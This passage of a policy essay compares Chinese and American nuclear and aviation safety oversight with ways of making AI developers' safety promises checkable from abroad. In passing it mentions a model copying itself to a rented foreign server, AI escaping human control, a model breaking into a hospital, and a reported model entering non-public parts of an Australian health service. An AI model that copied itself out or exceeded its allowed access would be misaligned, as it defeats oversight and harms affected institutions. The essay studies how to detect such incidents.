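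An IAEA team reviewed the Japanese regulator in 2007 and judged it effectively independent, suggesting only that the law make this clearer. Foreign reviewers who visit for two weeks can read the rules and interview staff, but they may not learn what officials and companies agree in private. Japan created a separate regulator in 2012.

### China's reactors

State-owned companies, chiefly China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear (CGN), control China's nuclear power stations. The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), founded in 1984, licenses the reactors and keeps inspectors at the plants. It belongs to the environment ministry, while other agencies plan the industry's growth, so it is more separate from the industry's promoters than Japan's regulator was. But its head has the rank of vice-minister, no higher than the head of CNNC, which could make overruling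 the company awkward.

Foreigners have been involved in China's nuclear power industry from the start. French companies supplied the reactors for Daya Bay, China's first large commercial plant, which opened near Hong Kong in 1994. China later bought designs from Canada, Russia and the United States. IAEA teams reviewed China's nuclear safety regulator, the NNSA, in 2010 and 2016 and pressed for it to get more resources. Engineers from other countries also inspect Chinese plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

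After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Beijing stopped approving new reactors for about 19 months and checked the existing ones. This was a considerable sacrifice, because China was building more reactors than any other country at the time. It is good evidence that Beijing will slow an industry it favours when it fears a disaster.

The safety record is weaker evidence. In 2019 the government said that no Chinese nuclear power plant had ever had an event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale. But serious accidents are so rare that even a dangerous fleet would usually avoid them. Suppose China's reactors have run for 600 reactor-years, and each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage per year, ten times a common design target. The fleet would still have a 55% chance (e^−0.6) of no such accident. Minor faults are more common and reveal more, if the operator reports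 them honestly.

### The Taishan fuel leak

One such fault occurred at Taishan, a plant about 130 km west of Hong Kong. CGN owns 51% of it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China says nuclear plant operating safely after radiation report*. EDF, the state-controlled French utility, owns 30%, and a Guangdong energy company has the remaining 19%, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Framatome, an EDF subsidiary, designed the reactors and helped to run them.

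EDF learned in October 2020 that radioactive gases were building up in the cooling water of reactor 1, a sign of damaged fuel rods. The reactor kept running. CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021) reports that in late May 2021 Framatome told the US Energy Department about a possible problem. On 3 June the company asked for the permission it needed under US export controls to use American technical data in the repair.

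Framatome sent a more urgent memo on 8 June, warning of an "imminent radiological threat". It wrote that the NNSA had more than doubled the limit on gas releases above which the plant would have to shut down. By 30 May the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit. If the memo was right, the reactor's releases were more than 1.8 times the old limit, under which it would already have had to shut down.

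The memo's wording may have exaggerated the danger. CNN explained that the Energy Department could grant the waiver for only two reasons, one of which was an imminent radiological threat. US officials held several White House meetings about the plant but did not think it had reached a crisis.

On the night of 13 June, the plant said that radiation around it was normal. CNN, which had obtained the documents, published its report on 14 June. EDF then confirmed that noble gases had increased in the reactor's primary circuit (Roxburgh, 2021). On 15 June, the Chinese foreign ministry said that safety was guaranteed (Hong Kong Free Press, *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant*, 2021).

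On 16 June the environment ministry gave a fuller explanation, saying that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had probably been damaged. It denied raising the limit on radiation outside the plant and said the NNSA had approved an unrelated limit on gas in the cooling water. Monitoring in Hong Kong found nothing unusual.

On 22 July EDF said that in France it would have shut the reactor down. CGN did so on 30 July and restarted the reactor in August 2022. EDF traced the damage to mechanical wear, which it had also seen in French reactors.

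Nobody outside the plant is known to have been harmed, and a few leaking rods are a familiar problem that operators can often manage without shutting down the reactor, so the NNSA may have made a reasonable technical decision. But it does not seem to have told the public about the damaged fuel until after a foreign broadcaster did. Idling the reactor would have cost CGN money every day. That incentive may encourage careful maintenance, as in Hausman's reactor study, but it can also tempt an owner to keep a faulty reactor running.

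Outsiders learned of the problem because a foreign partner had inside information, American law forced it to explain itself to the US government, and someone gave the papers to a journalist. This combination is unusual, and if CGN had used only Chinese designs and suppliers, the public might never have heard of the leak.

### How Chinese airlines became safer

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) once both ran and regulated the country's airlines. Between 1987 and 1991 it handed daily operations to six separate airlines, according to *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus, 2010), a US Federal Aviation Administration history. China had 40 airlines by 1994, and the CAAC struggled to keep up.

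Some of China's worst air crashes came after it separated the aviation regulator from the airlines. In 1992 a crash in Nanjing killed 107 people and another near Guilin killed 141, and state media blamed "slack safety controls", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*. A crash near Xi'an killed 160 people in 1994. The regulator still had too few inspectors to supervise the airlines.

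*How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007) reports that Boeing began offering free safety courses to Chinese controllers and airline staff barely a week after the Xi'an crash, because its executives feared that more accidents would hurt sales. Boeing and the FAA then helped China rewrite its aviation rules. Chinese officials also knew that the FAA was assessing foreign airlines and might restrict their flights to the United States.

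These measures were not enough. In 2002 a plane crashed in South Korea, killing 129 people, and weeks later another crashed off Dalian, killing 112. Investigators blamed pilots for the first and an arsonist for the second. China's leaders put Yang Yuanyuan, an airline pilot, in charge of the CAAC and made clear that he had to meet world standards or expect another shake-up. He temporarily stopped Chinese airlines from flying domestic routes after midnight and limited new routes. At crucial points the agency also threatened to halt deliveries of new aircraft.

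Yang opened the industry to foreign inspection too. When a plane crashed at Baotou in 2004, he let foreign investigators visit within hours. China also allowed the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, to audit every Chinese carrier and eventually release its findings.

Boeing calculated that the accident rate of Chinese airlines fell roughly tenfold between the mid-1990s and 2007. Safer aircraft probably explain some of this drop, but fatality rates rose in Africa and parts of the former Soviet Union over the same period. Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul* credits a single accountable official and a willingness to copy good rules. But Fuller relies heavily on Pasztor's account, and neither can separate the effect of Yang's orders from that of foreign training.

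Chinese airlines' crash record is at least long enough to be informative. They flew more than 8.5 million hours between the Baotou crash and October 2007 without another. If their underlying rate had been one crash every 2 million hours, the chance of such a run would have been only about 1% (e^−4.25). After a crash in August 2010, they went more than 11 years without another fatal one.

International auditors also rate the regulator highly. China scored 90.19% in a 2024 audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, according to a paper the CAAC presented to ICAO. ICAO reported a world average of 67.71% at the end of that year. The score measures whether a country has the right laws, inspectors and procedures. Accident investigation was the weakest area worldwide, at 56.05%.

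### The China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 of state-owned China Eastern fell from 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. The preliminary report by the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and gave no cause. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials suspected someone in the cockpit of causing the crash. The CAAC said US investigators had denied leaking information, according to Global Times' *US investigators tell CAAC they did not release China Eastern MU5735 crash* (2022).

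Those investigators came from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which joined the inquiry because the plane was American-made. In the NTSB's laboratory, they recovered data showing that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position during level flight. They finished their report on 1 July 2022 but could not publish it, because ICAO's rules forbid foreign participants to release findings without the consent of the country leading the investigation.

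Under an exception in American law, the NTSB must release its records once the foreign country publishes a final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first, according to the NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*. The day before the second anniversary, Silva (2024), an NTSB investigator, warned the CAAC by email that public requests could begin the next day. She said she would prefer that the CAAC release the data in its own final report.

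The CAAC issued a short statement on that anniversary and has published no update since, according to Regan in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*. AirlineGeeks reported in *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* that the CAAC refused a request for information in 2025, citing "potential risks to national security and social stability". An anonymous Chinese citizen then applied to the NTSB in January 2026, according to *China Eastern MU5735* on the aviation blog Fliegerfaust. The NTSB released its report around the start of May, and Chinese platforms began removing posts about it within about a day.

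The American documents do not settle what happened. *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* (Chen and Broderick) reports that the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026), a former NTSB investigator thought that back-and-forth movements of the control wheel suggested a struggle, but another expert called the evidence inconclusive. The NTSB recovered the cockpit voice recording, which might show who moved the switches, but sent it to the CAAC and kept no copy.

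China had still not published a final report by November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Investigators normally aim to finish within a year, but only about half of the accidents investigated under the international rules lead to a published final report, so China is not unusual. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, said governments usually blame a lack of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the plane down deliberately. A lack of experts is an unlikely explanation in China's case, because its regulator scored 90% in its audit.

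The CAAC also has a conflict of interest, because it is investigating the crash of a plane whose airline it supervises and whose crew it licensed. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the FAA and can blame it. ICAO has updated its investigation rules to deal with such conflicts, according to CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*.

China's airlines can be among the safest in the world while its government hides the cause of their worst recent crash. A state-linked AI developer could likewise be generally careful while its government conceals an accident, so the developer's conduct and the government's openness have to be judged separately. Secrecy still keeps others from learning from the accident. If a pilot did crash the plane deliberately, airlines elsewhere would want to know whether anyone had noticed warning signs.

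### Boeing and its regulator

A private company can also gain too much influence over its regulator. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees and controls their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing this work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

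Boeing was then developing the 737 Max, which had new software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA staff who set the pilots' training requirements did not know this. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

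A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had concealed information and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and families.

China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, grounded the Boeing 737 Max on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The FAA waited two more days, by which time most of the world had acted. This doesn't prove that the CAAC is generally stricter, because the United States and China were in a trade war and Boeing was not China's national champion. Boeing's deliveries to China fell from 192 planes in 2018 to 45 in 2019, according to the USC US-China Institute. Regulators seem to find it easier to be strict with another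 country's manufacturer, as the US agency CAISI does when it names Chinese AI models and publishes their faults.

AI regulators are at least as dependent on companies as the FAA was. Chinese developers run most of the CAC's registration tests themselves, and California lets developers write their own risk thresholds. AI regulators also have nothing comparable to the FAA's detailed standards for a safe aircraft, which were built up over decades of crashes.

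### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Safety commitments from state-run nuclear operators and airlines were most credible when the regulator was separate from the industry's promoters, foreigners could inspect the operators, and the operators needed foreign suppliers or markets. The commitments were also more credible because an accident anywhere would hurt the whole industry. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

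CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which also promotes AI. Japan had a similar arrangement for nuclear power before Fukushima. The CAC is further from industrial policy, but its tests focus on content. In the United States, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Moving these testers to separate agencies would remove one conflict of interest but would not give them enough expertise. Nuclear regulators have time to train experts because a reactor design lasts for decades, whereas AI models change within months and most of the people who understand the newest ones work for developers.

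No foreign body is known to have examined a Chinese AI developer's internal practices the way IATA examined Chinese airlines. American developers have let the UK AI Security Institute test their models, but on terms the developers negotiated. AI developers also have a stronger reason than airlines do to keep inspectors out, because an inspector could steal an unreleased model.

Foreign suppliers have a weaker interest in AI safety than Boeing had in Chinese aviation safety. After a 737 crash, passengers might avoid Boeing's planes, but few people would blame Nvidia for an attack by a model trained on its chips. The FAA also let Chinese airlines fly to the United States if they met its standards, whereas American chip controls are mainly meant to keep China behind, so a Chinese developer cannot gain access to better chips by testing its models more carefully.

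Access to foreign customers could depend on meeting safety standards, as access to airports does. Comac, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer, is trying to sell its C919 airliner abroad. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company said certification by Western regulators would improve the plane's chances. Hospitals and banks could similarly require a foreign safety test before they buy access to a Chinese AI model. This would do little about open-weight models, which people can download without buying access.

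Such dependence can also fade. China now builds its own reactors and airliners, and wants to make its own advanced chips. As foreign partners leave, they lose influence and learn less about what goes wrong. The Taishan reactor incident and the China Eastern crash became better known because Western companies had built the equipment.

Reactor operators share a fear of accidents, and this is probably where AI developers resemble them least. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors that had nothing wrong with them. American operators had already concluded from Three Mile Island that the worst-run plant could ruin them all, and in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another.

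Suppose that helping a neighbouring plant halves its chance of an accident this year from 1% to 0.5%. If an accident there would also close your plant and lose you 1,000, the help is worth an expected 5 to you. But if the accident would instead send you customers worth 200, helping would lose you an expected 1, plus the cost of the help itself. An AI developer may well gain from a rival's accident in the same way, since the rival's customers can switch models in an afternoon. It would lose only if the accident were bad enough to make governments restrict every developer.

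AI accidents can also be much harder to notice than reactor accidents or plane crashes. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout within days, and nobody can hide a missing airliner for long. If a model copied itself to a rented server abroad, there might be no wreckage and no victim who knew what had happened.

Nuclear operators and airlines mostly strengthened their safety systems after fatal accidents or meltdowns. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, formed three years after Chernobyl. People may not get the same chance to learn if an AI system escapes human control.

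## Ways to make promises checkable from abroad

Chinese airlines gained foreign trust partly by letting foreign auditors inspect them. An AI developer could make similar offers to people who cannot otherwise inspect it, if its government allows. An offer is most informative when a developer planning to break its promises would be afraid to make it.

### Foreign testing before release

A developer could let a foreign tester examine an unreleased model, including a version without filters or safety training. The tester would learn what the model can do before anyone can download it, and could check the developer's results. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. No Chinese developer is known to have given a Western government the same access.

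The developer's most obvious worry is theft of the model's weights. It could keep them on its own computers and make the testers work there, but American testers who found that the model had an unusual hacking skill would still learn something of interest to American intelligence. Good questions about nuclear or biological weapons can also reveal what the testers' own government knows. A country on workable terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might be able to run the tests instead.

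*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement, discussed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, in which countries would share tests and recognize each other's results. Each country could then test its own developers, who would not have to give foreigners any access, but other countries would have to rely on the testers' honesty.

Foreigners could reduce this dependence by repeating a random sample of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did. Suppose a Chinese institute certifies 20 models and covers up failures in two of them. A foreign team that retests five models at random has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two, and a 76% chance if it retests ten.

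### Publishing full results

A developer could report every safety test it ran, including the ones that went badly, with the number of attempts and the pass mark. This has few drawbacks beyond embarrassment and some editing to remove details that would help an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long reports, but readers cannot tell which tests the companies left out.

A developer could let outsiders check that it kept to its original pass marks by committing to a test plan in advance. Before testing begins, it would write down the tests and pass marks, run the document through a hash function, and publish the result. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about a long document but changes completely if a single word changes. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the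 pass marks are the same. The developer could still cheat by preparing several plans and revealing only the most flattering, so it would need to register just one plan for each model.

Even a complete report may contain invented numbers, and outsiders would struggle to catch them unless the weights are open.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees know things that outsiders cannot learn by testing a model, such as whether DeepSeek's ethics committee met before a release. A developer that protects whistleblowers discloses nothing at first, but it gives up control over what outsiders may learn later.

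Suppose 50 employees know that a company skipped a required test. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 5%. If better whistleblower protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of a report rises to 64%. In practice colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal officials or certain people inside the company. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

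China already pays people who report concealed workplace accidents, but those reports go to Chinese officials. An engineer at a Chinese developer who told a foreign institute about a loss-of-control incident could face prosecution if officials classified the incident as secret. A developer such as DeepSeek cannot remove that risk by itself, but Beijing could do so by declaring that safety test results and loss-of-control incidents are not state secrets and naming an outside body that may receive reports about them.

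### Stock-exchange duties in Hong Kong

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies listed there must disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. Inside information means specific facts that are not generally known and would probably have a material effect on the share price. If a company fails to disclose it, a tribunal can fine the company or its directors up to HK$8 million, and investors who lose money as a result can sue.

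The rule protects investors, and many safety failures would affect them too little to require disclosure. If a developer worth HK$200 billion spent HK$100 million repairing the damage after one of its models broke into a foreign hospital, the cost would be 0.05% of its value, and the company could argue that it had no duty to announce anything. That argument would be much harder to make if the break-in threatened to get its models banned from a major market.

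Hong Kong's securities regulator can also waive the duty to disclose if disclosure would break the law of another jurisdiction, including mainland China. Separate mainland rules from 2023 require companies with overseas listings, including those in Hong Kong, to get approval before they disclose documents containing state secrets or work secrets. Z.ai could therefore have a genuine legal reason not to tell investors about an incident it had reported to the CAC.

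A stock market listing still gives outsiders a financial reason to catch a lie. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, might pay experts to retest a model if they suspected that the company had exaggerated its safety. But both companies listed to raise capital, so a careless developer had as much reason to list as a careful one.

### European duties in exchange for customers

A Chinese developer could accept the EU's AI Act in full and sign its Code of Practice. The Act requires foreign developers of the most capable models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep technical documents ready for the AI Office. The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This would give outsiders an inspector with no stake in Chinese industrial policy, although the public would see little of what the inspector found.

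No Chinese company was among the code's first signatories in August 2025. DeepSeek's record with European regulators is mixed. In January 2025 the company told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it, and the authority blocked DeepSeek's app. A year later, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot makes things up.

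According to Graylin, foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese developers. He also found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

Developers can leave the European market, which limits how much Europe can demand of them. A developer with worldwide sales of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €30 million under the 3% rule. If it expects future profits of only €20 million from Europe, it would rather leave than pay. The fine is a much stronger threat to a developer that expects €200 million.

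### Checking the use of computing power

Training a frontier model takes so many chips for so long that it is hard to hide from anyone with access to the data centre. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 10,000 chips about 289 days or 100,000 chips about 29 days. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters and ask the owners of large ones to declare where their chips are and keep records of how the chips are used.

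Such records could show whether a developer that promised to pause training had done so, as OpenAI said it did in September 2026. They would show almost nothing about whether the finished model was dangerous or had been tested, and they would miss chips that the owner had not declared.

No government is known to have checked another country's training runs in this way. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in, but even that is sensitive. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip it made for China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of American software that recorded what the chips were computing.

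### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US and China have begun to discuss warning each other about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each side report any serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the US one calls the technology "super intelligence".

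Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on the eve of the Shenzhen summit that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what the other side should do after an alert.

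The summit does not seem to have settled these questions. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session planned for November took place separately.

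The channel could be most useful when a model accidentally attacks something and the victim might blame a government. A speech text published by Tsinghua University warns that rivals could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A prompt alert might prevent this mistake, though the recipient would have to consider whether the sender was passing off an intelligence operation as the work of a runaway model.

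Governments have less reason to report incidents that the other side would never discover. Washington would therefore learn little from the channel about a Chinese developer's hidden failures. The channel would also leave out third countries. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted the Australian government.

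A government also has to learn of an incident before it can pass on a warning. China's four-hour reporting rule gives its government an advantage in learning of incidents, at least those that damage Chinese networks. American developers have no general federal duty to report incidents, so the US government might first learn of one from a company's blog post.

Graylin and colleagues cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. Under it, the American and Soviet navies followed common rules to avoid collisions and misunderstandings, and met every year to review incidents. An AI version could start with a shared list of incident types and a regular meeting, neither of which requires much trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

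### Which agencies could make it work

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed after the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the talks being run by generalists who had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models. It finds the same gap today, since the officials who understand the models have no power to make decisions about them, and the decision-makers often lack that understanding.

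| Body | Relevant knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests unreleased models from five American developers | Cannot block a release |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024 | No power over releases |
| US National Security Agency | Hacking and classified capability tests | Influential, but the testing framework is voluntary |
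| US Treasury | Little experience with AI | Leads the talks and has the president's backing |
| CAC | Security reviews of public chatbots | Can refuse registration |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Trains and tests advanced models | No known legal power to demand another developer's model |
| China's commerce ministry | Trade and export controls | Can negotiate, but cannot direct the army or security agencies |

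The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session of the new China-US dialogue on AI was part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University describes this as practical because trade negotiators meet often and already have working contacts. But they might also trade an answer about a dangerous model for a concession on tariffs.

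CAISI is the natural American partner for technical talks, but its position is insecure. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his past work at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, does no testing itself, though its members include testers such as CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. The misuse of AI to make nuclear or biological weapons may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire them. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss, because each side suspects the other of using AI to carry them out.

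### Sanctions and suspicion

People at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions make their models less safe. They argued that a company short of chips will use the ones it has to train and sell its next model first, and will cut corners on testing. Chinese engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to domestic chips, which Graylin's contacts described as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Several said the United States would make more computing power available if it really cared about safety.

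This is probably partly true, because thorough tests of AI agents can require thousands of long runs. But tests normally need far less computing power than training. If testing took 2% of a developer's computing power and the developer's total then halved, the same tests would take 4%. Most developers could spare that much if they wanted to, and extra chips would also let them train more dangerous models. Graylin himself found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, which suggests that many would use extra chips for something else.

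Foreign governments could cheaply test a developer's claim that it lacks chips for safety testing by offering computing time reserved for such tests, on machines run by an independent body. A developer that really lacks the chips should welcome the offer, at least for a model whose weights it plans to publish anyway.

Sanctions hinder verification more obviously. According to Graylin, much of China's frontier training still relies on advanced Nvidia chips that developers access through partners abroad. A developer that declared all its computing power would show American officials which suppliers to cut off. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. Z.ai is also on the US Entity List, so an American tester might need a licence to send it software or technical data.

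Removing companies from such lists was the most common request Graylin heard. He suggests conditionally removing a few non-sensitive companies as a trial, because Washington could put them back. If removal depended on testing by outsiders, a developer would have something valuable to lose by cheating. But the developer would also have to believe that Washington would keep the agreement, and the people Graylin met doubted that it would.

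In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in bad faith and recommends narrow talks backed by maximum pressure on export controls. This approach would preserve America's bargaining power, but it would also give Chinese developers more to hide.

Official speeches are weak evidence that a government would let anyone check its safety commitments, because it can easily make such speeches either way. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes Xi calling in July for measures "to forestall loss of control". Graylin reports that Chinese regulators still care mainly about controlling information, while his co-author Triolo sees their thinking beginning to change.

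### American developers seen from Beijing and Brussels

American promises are hard to check from Beijing for similar reasons. Asia Society writes that cooperation between Washington and the leading labs reinforces Beijing's view that the labs are part of the American national-security state. The June executive order provides for a classified benchmark to decide which models need government testing. Chinese officials cannot see that benchmark, just as Americans cannot see the scores that Chinese companies send to the CAC.

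Chinese testers are worse off than American ones in one way, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and do not offer them in mainland China. The two companies could let a tester from a third country examine their models and publish the results without the companies' or Washington's approval. They would probably need to consult Washington first, since in June it treated foreign access to two Claude models as an export.

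Other American safeguards are also designed for Americans. SB 53 does not protect an OpenAI engineer who reports a danger to the Chinese or Brazilian government. Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to report cybersecurity breaches of its own systems to investors within four business days of deciding they are material. The US attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. Hong Kong has a similar exception, but the American rule limits how long the delay can last.

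Officials in Brussels have more power. They can demand documents from American developers, test their models and fine them. Most of the leading American companies have signed at least the safety chapter of the code, though Meta refused. But the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, so the Commission might hesitate to punish a company that Washington favours. American developers also cannot promise Europeans that their models will stay available, because that decision may not be theirs.

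### Which measures separate developers best

The ranking below depends on how much more likely a sincere developer would be than an insincere one to accept or pass each measure. It assumes that the developer accepts the strict version of each measure.

| Rank | Measure | Why an insincere developer would avoid it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign testing before release, with freedom to publish | It cannot choose the questions or hide a bad result | Submit a safer version than the one it releases |
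| 2 | Protected whistleblowing to an outside body | Any employee could expose it | Tell very few people |
| 3 | EU duties | A regulator without a stake can inspect and fine it | Leave the market |
| 4 | Full published results | Others may repeat the tests | Keep the weights closed |
| 5 | Checks on computing power | Inspectors could catch secret training | Use undeclared chips |
| 6 | Stock-exchange duties | False statements bring lawsuits | Argue that the incident was immaterial |

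Foreign testing ranks first because it produces evidence before release, when an insincere developer has the most to hide. To detect whether the developer released a different model from the one tested, testers can record a hash of the weights they examined and compare it with a hash of the published weights. This does not work for a closed model, whose weights are not published, so someone would have to check the company's servers. Whistleblowing could reveal more, but it ranks lower because it depends on someone being brave enough to speak.

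European duties rank above published results because the Commission can demand documents that a company would never publish. For open-weight models the order might reverse, since thousands of people can repeat a published test and only one regulator enforces the Act. Checks on computing power would rank first for a promise to pause training, but a developer could easily pass those checks while skipping biological tests. The US–China channel is not in the table because governments would use it, and their participation would not be evidence about any one developer.

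A developer's refusal to allow foreign testing is harder to interpret when its government may have forbidden it to accept. Suppose half of China's developers are sincere, but Beijing's restrictions mean that only 10% of the sincere ones and 2% of the others accept. A developer that accepts then has an 83% chance of being sincere, while one that declines has a 48% chance, down only slightly from 50%. Foreigners should therefore give a lot of credit to the first Chinese developer that opens an unreleased model to outside testers, and hold very little against the rest until Beijing makes clear that they may do the same.
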